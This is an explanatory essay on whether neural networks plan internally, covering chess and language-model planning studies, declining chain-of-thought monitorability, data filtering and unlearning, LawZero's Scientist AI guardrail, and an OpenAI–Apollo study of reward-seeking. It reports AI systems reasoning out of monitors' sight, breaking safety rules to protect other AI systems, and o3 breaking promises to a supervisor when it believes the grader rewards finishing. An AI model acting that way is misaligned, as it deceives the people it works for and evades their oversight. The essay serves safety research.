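A network can have a look-ahead mechanism that does not determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues read off which move the network would have chosen had it stopped after each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one, and called these forgotten puzzles. In nearly half of them, the winning line ended in checkmate. The look-ahead worked in these puzzles much as it does in those the network solves. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that estimates winning chances rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

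The late layers favoured cautious play. The winning line involved giving up a piece in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in about two thirds the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers altered the network's activity in a late layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved, so caution is often but not always a mistake. The training objective did not require this caution. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move. Caution presumably helped the network in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it was wrong.

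This resembles the bandit experiments, in which a language model computed the right button and pressed another. Someone who judged Leela's network by its moves would miss its ability to look ahead, and someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism would predict the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues raise the concern that, in deployed models generally, a habit that hides a capacity in familiar situations might not hide it in unfamiliar ones.

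### Planned words in language models

A language model produces text one token at a time and is trained to predict the next one, but it could still settle on a later word in advance. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by having the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to a word or idea. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit".

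Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this experiment into a definition. A model is planning a later word if, at some earlier point, it has a feature that favours that word, and weakening the feature there changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word. If the feature matters only just before the word appears, the model is improvising. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, the small version of Google's Gemma 2, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature passed the test. The rhyme seems to have come from cues about sound and about compulsion, such as "had to grab", that combined only at the last word.

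The same small model did plan in some programming problems. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The model was already favouring that "1" at a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers weakened the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket where the comma should have gone, and the program failed its test. Across 60 problems, the model moved between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. A version without instruction tuning also planned but carried out its plans less well, so instruction tuning seems to have refined an existing ability.

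Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested five open Qwen-3 models of increasing size. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To answer "accountant", a model has to write "an" first, so it must represent the noun before it writes the article. Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an". Removing its features for "accountant" and similar words made it worse at this, and boosting such features in mid-sized models that had failed made those models much better.

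Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line on the new sound about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme fitted the new sound no better than the original words had. These models could keep a target rhyme without arranging the rest of the line to reach it, and they rarely planned several tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to do better, because it supplies the correct earlier words at each step, so a model never has to recover from its own poor word choices. They expect reinforcement learning to put more pressure on a model to plan, since it must continue from its own earlier words.

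The couplet and code experiments show parts of a planning loop, a target and some working backwards from it, in models that learned mostly by predicting text. However, choosing a word a few tokens early falls far short of pursuing a goal in the world.

### What the tests can miss

To test for planning, researchers in these studies decode a plan from the network's activity, intervene on it, or give the network more computing time and see whether it improves.

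Decoding is the easiest evidence to misread. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that a network has but doesn't use. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probes for Sokoban gave weight both to the path channels and to channels that were merely correlated with them. Their attempts to change the player's next move succeeded 21% of the time through a probe and 53% of the time through the path channels for the player's movement. Probing can also miss planning that does occur. Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance that the network would plan square by square, and they would have found nothing if they had guessed wrong.

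An intervention can show that something inside the network affects its behavior, which decoding cannot, but it can miss effects spread over many components. Cruz could decode the opponent's replies from Leela's network, yet patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect. Either the network doesn't use the information, or it uses it by a route that patching one square at a time doesn't reveal. Strong interventions may also break the model. Nainani and colleagues labeled cases "can't say" when the text had turned to nonsense, because losing the later word then didn't show whether the model had planned it. They used the same label when the supposedly planned word was already in the prompt.

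Extra computing time is a useful test for a network that runs in ticks. Bush and colleagues found that the benefit from thinking time appeared during training together with the internal plans. But an ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. The usual way to give it more time is to let it write more, and the test then measures the written reasoning. A network that finishes its search in the time it normally has would also gain nothing from more.

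Positive results on all three tests, as for Sokoban, make a strong case for planning, but negative results on all three make a much weaker case against it, because each test can fail for reasons unrelated to planning. The number of possible experiments adds to the difficulty. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every position of a 100-token text would take around 40 million experiments. Nainani and colleagues needed several rounds of filtering to make the search feasible, even for a model far smaller than those in commercial use. Hanna and Ameisen note that open tools for this kind of analysis are still rare for models above eight billion parameters.

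### A proof that capable agents have world models

Since inspection is so laborious, it would help to be able to tell from a system's abilities what must be inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. Goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. An agent has failure rate δ (delta) if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The researchers show that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities, with an error of at most

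√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the transition in question. Take P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, with δ = 0. If the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. With 201 steps it is at most 0.05. An agent with only half the best possible success rate still gives an error of at most 0.1 if it manages goals of 101 steps. Agents that can reach distant goals, even unreliably, must therefore have accurate information about how their world works.

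A lever that lights a lamp with an unknown probability illustrates the method. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet either by lighting the lamp at most k times in 100 pulls or by lighting it more than k times in 100 pulls. The agent's first action commits it to one of these options. A competent agent chooses the more likely one, so its choice switches as k passes the typical number of successes. If it switches around 30, the probability is about 0.3. The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability from the agent's choices, without asking it to report a belief.

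The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the very next state. Richens and colleagues constructed one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about them. The method can also miss rare events, since an imperfect agent need not have learned them. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked better than the theorem guarantees. The average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals, even though they failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

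None of this shows that a capable agent searches. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem. An experimenter could extract the transition probabilities from the table, even though using it requires only lookup, because somebody did the searching when compiling it. The theorem does imply that an agent good at long and varied goals must have predictive knowledge of its world. Determining whether the agent runs a planning loop or uses stored answers requires looking inside it.

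### Reasoning that nobody can read

Planning in language models used to be easier to look for, because reasoning models write out their working in a chain of thought. If a difficult plan had to pass through that text, a person or another program could read it there. In early 2026 some evidence favoured this view. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reported that models plan only a short way ahead internally while they write out their reasoning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) gave models path-finding problems on networks of points without letting them write anything down. Small transformers worked out strategies of up to three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples. Even a strategy that a model had learned in training carried over only to eight steps. Vastly larger models had gained only a few steps, which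 Xu took as support for monitoring written reasoning.

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for models the institute had tested earlier.

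OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text during pretraining, and that some architecture changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can follow a model, but expects models to become harder to follow through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. If these findings hold, unwritten reasoning comes partly from pretraining, so developers cannot prevent it simply by leaving out reinforcement learning.

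Solving a 40-minute mathematics problem does not involve planning to change anything in the world. The model may be searching internally, or it may be drawing on extensive mathematical skill built up in training, and a score can't show which. Xu counted steps along a path and AISI estimated minutes of a student's time, so their results can't be converted into each other. Both results still mean that someone trying to verify that no planning loop is running can no longer assume that a short answer with no working took little computation. The alternative is to examine the network directly. Methods for doing this have explained one Sokoban player in detail and found larger models planning a few words ahead, but they cannot yet rule out planning in any large model.

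A planning loop is easier to check when it runs across separate calls to the model than when it runs inside a single answer. To continue from one call to the next, a plan needs something to carry it, such as saved text, a memory file or a change made through a tool, and the designer controls those channels and can inspect them. A search inside a single answer leaves no trace outside the network, and what happens there depends on what the network learned in training.

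## What would taking out planning knowledge achieve?

A designer who cannot rule out a planning loop by looking inside a model might prefer to remove its knowledge of planning, because a system cannot use what it lacks. A clever prompt may get a model to drop a refusal, but it cannot draw out facts the model never learned. Missing knowledge also looks easier to test for than motives. An examiner can ask a few hundred questions and see whether the answers beat guessing, while a system with a hidden goal might give the same answers as a system without one.

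Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, took a related view in a 2021 conversation with another researcher, Richard Ngo. He expected that about 98% of the first workable design, if anyone ever found one, would consist of not thinking about topics that the task didn't need and that were close to the ability to invent something dangerous. The other 2% would be thinking about the dangerous topic that the task did need, without choosing a strategy that killed people. Yudkowsky was describing what a system thinks about while it works, but a system may know things it never thinks about. Keeping the knowledge out altogether would be a more thorough way to keep a system from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need.

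### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can remove knowledge before or after a model learns it. In filtering, software goes through the training text and drops the documents on the unwanted subject. Unlearning starts from a model that already knows the subject and trains it further until it stops showing the knowledge. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, give the usual objective, which the extra training tries to make as small as possible:

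total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retention loss

The forgetting loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted subject. The retention loss is low when the model keeps its other abilities, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight that loss gets. The simplest forgetting loss, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it reads such text.

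Unlearning has a poor record against fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen text. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo existing protections of this kind. One explanation is that training a finished model tends to change its behaviour superficially and leave the underlying ability intact.

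### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering lasts longer. They wanted a language model that knew ordinary biology but lacked knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as altering viruses.

Their filter had two stages. A language model used 24,453 papers on the subject to list terms characteristic of it. A second, smaller model then judged whether each training document with at least two of these terms was really about the subject. The researchers could also skip the second stage and remove every document the list caught, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The full filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion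 parameters and 550 billion training tokens, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores in other subjects, including high-school and college biology, showed no clear loss.

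The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their models on the papers the filter was built to catch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which has nothing to do with weapons, quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

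The protection failed when the prompt contained the information. For 1,000 further questions, the researchers supplied the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this because it interferes with using the information as well as recalling it. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A model that can search the web has much the same access to the information as one given the abstract.

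### How long the ignorance lasts

Later work has made filtering stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was only equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. The effect grew with the size of the model, and performance on biology fell slightly.

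*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined the two methods. It filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The resulting model, which had about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed by a model with filtering alone. But the original training used roughly 20 billion tokens, so an attacker still needed only about one token for every 10,000 the developer had used.

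*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the protection in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle, because WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

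Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences as language models process text. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80. Their results also show that models can learn about a removed subject from related ones. As the filtered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did, although they had trained on no viral proteins.

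Researchers also disagree about why filtered models relearn slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that missing information doesn't explain the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* and can't guarantee such resistance by itself. Filtering is still a serious proposal for narrow and dangerous subjects, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared filters for weapons-related text among its priorities.

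### Planning theory is a different kind of subject

The results of filtering training data depend on what developers try to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering can give lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It has not done so for simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or for some very specialised topics. They leave open whether it can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking computers, which is tied to defending them.

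O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because scientific facts are precise and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, while a tendency requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. Planning theory seems to consist of precise facts, so one might expect removing it to have a similar effect to removing virology.

But planning theory is far shorter than virology. The rules of the half-finished product and the Bellman equation together fit in a paragraph, and a page could add value iteration and a tree search. An attacker who wants to restore a model's knowledge of virology has to find thousands of specialised papers. Anyone can restore the core of planning theory by pasting a page into the prompt, and any university library has a shelf of textbooks for fine-tuning. So the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues rely on, the difficulty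 of obtaining the text, hardly exists here.

The theory is also spread across many fields. Filtering out documents that contain terms such as "Bellman equation" and "Markov decision process" would remove the textbooks, along with much of control engineering, operations research and economics. It would miss a general's memoirs, a chess column and a detective novel, all of which show people choosing steps toward an aim and changing course when something goes wrong. A filter broad enough to catch those would remove much of what people have written.

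Models can also learn a lot from a small amount of training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from the French phrases scattered through its English training documents. Examples of planning are far more common in English text than French phrases are. Casper and colleagues add that models sometimes infer general knowledge from pieces of information in the remaining data, and they ask whether unsafe abilities could emerge from documents that passed a filter.

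Yudkowsky doubted that such cuts were possible between closely related skills. In the 2021 conversation he compared them to building a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. He thought a designer might get it to refuse to drive a blue car, but training it to drive red cars would also give it the ability to drive blue ones. Planning a delivery round and planning an escape from supervision involve different goals and facts, but they can use the same method.

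### Planning with the theory gone

If a developer somehow removed all planning theory from a model, the model might still plan, as the Sokoban and chess networks did without being trained on any text. Language models that knew the theory often failed to act on it. Knowing the theory is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for running a planning loop, and failing every exam question on decision theory would not make a model safe.

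Zhao and colleagues came close to testing removal directly. They took three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and made each unlearn one of 20 well-known algorithms at a time. On average, the models' answers to at least 90% of test questions then revealed nothing about the algorithm. They next gave the models a programming problem that needed the algorithm, with a strict time limit for the program, and let them run code and revise it. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm.

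Several of the algorithms are planning methods. Breadth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman–Ford and Floyd–Warshall find shortest routes through a network, and Bellman–Ford works by repeating a form of Bellman's update. The Hungarian method matches workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded after unlearning for the two models that reason at length before answering.

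| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B, no hint | Qwen3-4B, step-by-step hint | Gemma-4-12B, no hint | Gemma-4-12B, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 56% | 86% | 88% | 100% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 42% | 85% | 97% | 91% |
| Breadth-first search | 36% | 59% | 31% | 100% |
| Bellman–Ford | 23% | 96% | 34% | 96% |
| Hungarian method | 0% | 24% | 0% | 17% |

Unlearning may leave traces, so the models could have remembered some of these algorithms instead of reinventing them. Either way, the removal plan has a problem. If the models reinvented the algorithms, removal doesn't last, and if they remembered them, the questions failed to detect what the models still knew. In both cases, a model that seemed not to know Dijkstra's algorithm could write a working version of it. That weakens the hope that a gap in knowledge is easy to verify, at least for methods that a model can work out from the problem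 itself, unlike facts such as which mutation makes a particular virus spread.

A cleaner experiment would use a model that had never read the theory. *Talkie*, described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, more than two decades before Bellman's 1954 paper. If Talkie could plan a journey or a campaign as well as a modern model of similar size and training, the theory would have added little to the modern model's planning.

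### What the theory still adds

The strongest reply is that the danger comes from what a system could do with planning theory, not from ordinary planning. A system that knows the theory can build a better planner than itself, either by improving its surrounding code or by writing the planner as a program. A system that knew optimal control could also recognise and correct flaws in planning learned without instruction, such as the Sokoban network's failure to account for route length.

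Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this. Without hints, all three models always failed to recover the same 9 of the 20 algorithms, mostly the harder ones. With step-by-step hints, each of the two reasoning models recovered all 20 at least once. Removing explicit theory could therefore keep a small model from finding the more sophisticated methods for a while, if nobody supplied them. Blocking the models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, also made them much less successful, which suggests that they rely heavily on recalling what they have read.

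How much protection this gives depends on the model's size and access. The models in the study were small, and larger ones may rediscover more of the theory. A system with internet access can look up the hard methods or download a planner, so removing the theory would work best in a system that is already cut off from the internet. Even then, it would limit how well the system planned but would not change its goals or its reasons for pursuing them.

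### The useful work that would go

A model without planning theory would be a poor assistant to anyone who schedules trains, stocks a warehouse, controls a robot arm or manages a power grid. It would also be less help to economists, who use the Bellman equation to study saving and investment, and to programmers working on route-finding and many other problems. The two reasoning models solved nearly all of Zhao and colleagues' problems before unlearning and about a third on average afterwards, though they largely kept their general skill at coding and mathematics.

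People who check AI systems would also lose a model that could read another system's records and point out that it is preparing for something. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, and that the models trained with only single words removed from the data learned to refuse medical questions more reliably. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model without planning theory might likewise recognise that a document was about planning but be unable to tell whether the plan was a delivery schedule or a way for the system to get around its operators.

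A developer can reduce such losses for dangerous biology by giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, as Rathi and Radford suggest. Few people need to know how to make a virus more infectious, but almost every business plans, so the list of trusted users for planning theory would include most customers.

Rathi and Radford suggest a narrower target that suits filtering better: text about how developers test and watch AI systems, such as descriptions of honeypots, which are staged temptations that show whether a model will misbehave when it thinks it can. This knowledge is precise, recent and found in fairly few documents. Without it, a system would still plan, but it would know less about the people and programs it might have to plan around. Web access would undo the protection, as it does for biology, and the model would be less useful for safety research. A developer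 who finds that loss too great could keep the text in and label it by source.

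## What does keeping consequences out of training achieve?

The most developed proposal for a system that knows how planning works but makes no plans starts with such labels. It is called Scientist AI and comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its core is a predictor, a system trained only to give accurate probabilities, with no preference about the effects of its answers. LawZero would keep planning textbooks, generals' memoirs and detective novels in the training data, but leave out any training signal that depends on how the system's answers affect the world.

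### Predicting an agent and being one

Bengio's group describes agency as having three pillars. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the ways a system can change its surroundings. Goal-directedness is a tendency to favour some outcomes and work towards them. These match the parts of a planning loop fairly well. Intelligence covers the world model and the search procedure, affordances are the action channel, and goal-directedness needs a goal or score. A trading program with access to a bank account has all three. Scientist AI should have high intelligence, no goal-directedness, and almost no affordances, because it can only output a probability.

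*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system can be very intelligent without having goals, because honestly predicting what agents will do is different from making predictions in order to influence events. A police analyst who works out which house a burglar will choose next has to follow the burglar's planning closely, but needn't want to steal anything. An analyst who names the wrong house to make a rival officer look foolish is acting as an agent, although the output is still an address and a probability. Richens and colleagues proved that agents able to reach many distant goals must have a world model. Scientist AI depends on the converse being false, meaning that a system can have an excellent world model without having goals.

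Current language models could acquire unwanted goals in two ways. They first learn to continue text written by people, and may imitate those people's desires to survive, win and be liked. Developers then reward them for answers that human or automatic judges approve of, which favours answers that influence the judge. Bengio and colleagues call the possible result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain behaviour that doesn't help with any user's task, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. Labelling text by source is meant to prevent imitation, and keeping consequences out of training removes the reward for influence.

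### Who said it, and whether it is true

The labelling step records every piece of training data as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, with the place and date. Most ordinary text is recorded as communication acts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record that the Society wrote this is true, but the predictor has to estimate separately the probability that the Earth is accelerating upwards.

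During training, whenever the data contain a record that someone claimed X, the system must consider the truth of X as a possible explanation for the claim. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule:

P(X | claim) = P(claim | X) P(X) / [ P(claim | X) P(X) + P(claim | not X) P(not X) ]

Suppose the probability of X starts at 50%. A careful newspaper would report X with probability 0.9 if X were true and 0.1 if X were false, so its report raises the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. A lobby group would assert X with probability 0.9 either way, so its press release leaves the probability at 50%.

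Scientist AI is also trained to explain text about planning. Suppose the data include a memo in which a minister describes how to keep inspectors away until a treaty is signed. A language model trained on the memo learns to write its next sentence, and so to continue the minister's plan. Scientist AI has to explain why the minister wrote the memo, perhaps by inferring that the ministry had something to hide and expected delay to work. It needs to understand planning as well as the language model does, but it is never trained to write as the minister.

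Bengio and colleagues state what labelling must do but don't supply an algorithm for it. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, because it has already learned from unlabelled text, so a developer would have to train Scientist AI from scratch. A harder question is whether the system would learn to treat "X is true" as a claim about the world. Outside mathematics and science, almost all its data would be things people said, so it might learn that "true" means "asserted by respectable sources". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the factual meaning because one fact can explain thousands of reports in different languages and settings, which is simpler than a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption that developers should test. It seems weakest where many sources have copied the same mistake, because one influential textbook then explains the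 reports as well as the truth would.

### Training on a fixed record

The model is trained to give the probabilities that follow, by Bayes' rule, from a fixed dataset and a starting preference for simple causal explanations. Bengio and colleagues call these probabilities the posterior. The training loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, is zero only when every answer equals the posterior.

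A further requirement, called consequence invariance, is that nothing in the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its deployed answers bring about, or because of what anyone expects or wants them to bring about. The rule also covers the choice of which saved version to release. For example, a developer would break it by giving three versions to customers and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best, because a version can forecast well by making its forecasts come true. Developers may still record what happened after deployment and add it to the dataset for a later training run, where it becomes ordinary evidence.

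The predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. When it predicts a bank run, training penalises it for departing from the posterior, but never for a bank run that the prediction causes.

One of the paper's examples shows that an accurate predictor can still have a hidden aim. A marker moves one step left or right at a time along a line of whole numbers. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and any figure from 25% to 75% comes true once published, as a forecast sometimes does when people react to it. Forecasts of 30% and 70% are therefore equally accurate. A predictor that secretly aimed to bring the marker to +3 could publish 75% whenever the marker was below 3 and 25% whenever it was above, and checking its accuracy would not reveal the aim.

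The formal version of consequence invariance excludes this predictor by symmetry. Left and right were equally likely to begin with, so swapping them throughout the future must leave the predictor's answers unchanged. If b(z) is the published probability minus one half when the marker is at position z, this requires

b(−z) = −b(z)

Steering the marker towards +3 means pushing right at both position 1 and position −1. This makes b(1) and b(−1) both positive, which breaks the condition. Steering towards 0 means pushing left at 1 and right at −1, which satisfies it. The condition therefore forbids steering to +3 but allows steering to 0, a gap that Bengio and colleagues point out. The protection is strong only when an outcome has many equally likely counterparts that the system can describe, and most real events have no exact mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require symmetry of the training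 process, not of each trained predictor, because a predictor with asymmetric errors would violate it.

### The guardrail

Consequences come back in at deployment, in ordinary code around the predictor. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the predictor how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It compares the two figures in log-odds:

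added risk = ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

Here p₁ is the probability of harm with release and p₀ is the probability without it. A negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold, the system gives no answer.

The same check can apply to another AI system's actions. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance of a serious outage at 0.1% without the patch and 0.3% with it. The added risk is about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the patch. If the patch raised the chance only to 0.11%, the added risk would be about 0.1 and the guardrail would allow it. The check assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which is false for a system that dispatches ambulances.

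The guardrail predicts results and scores them against a goal, but it only accepts or rejects proposals that come from elsewhere. People write its list of harms and set its threshold, and an auditor can read both.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training involves chance. The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the data, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with a system that never answered. They then prove that at every step of training

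probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, all the predictors that random starting weights could produce can be grouped into bands of nearly equal loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

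The proof is short. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times R_shell, so the same bound holds overall. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm requires many wrong answers that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot that could gradually push users into a crisis. For this to happen to 100 users, with 100 critical replies each, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

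The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative. But independence is unlikely, because one set of weights produces all 10,000 judgements. A predictor that hadn't learned how slow manipulation works would get most of them wrong for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that gap, R_shell would be at least 1%. The paper's appendix gives a more technical version of this concern. The argument from rarity can fail if the harmful errors barely change the loss, because training then does little to separate predictors that make them from those that don't.

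The paper argues that C_bad should be small because a training process that ignores consequences gives no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Danger might still happen to correlate with something that training does reward. The proof assumes a limit on this effect, and the paper doesn't show that any actual training process stays within that limit.

Researchers can't compute either number directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band of loss would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. Useful predictors are especially hard to sample because a network with random weights almost never has a loss as low as theirs.

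The safety case also requires the guardrail to work over a whole deployment when the predictor is perfectly honest, because small risks can add up. If ten releases each added 0.4 to the log-odds of harm, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.5, but together they could raise a 0.1% risk to about 5%. The dataset and the starting preferences must also be neutral, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that. Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that does not depend on the premise about C_bad. Given enough computation, a predictor approaches the posterior and so becomes as safe as the posterior is behind the same guardrail. This result does not cover the imperfect predictors that anyone could build.

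The argument explicitly leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, people who use an honest predictor to do harm, attacks through specially written questions, interactions between several predictors, and the safety of an agent built on top of the predictor. The announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats some of these limits but concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem supports this conclusion only for one risk, hidden goals in the predictor itself, and only if its premises hold.

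### What rewards do to a model's aims

This effort would be unnecessary if rewarding a model for results didn't affect what it aims at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, tested whether it does. The study used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

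A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score behave alike as long as the grader, the automatic program that scores answers, rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

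| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

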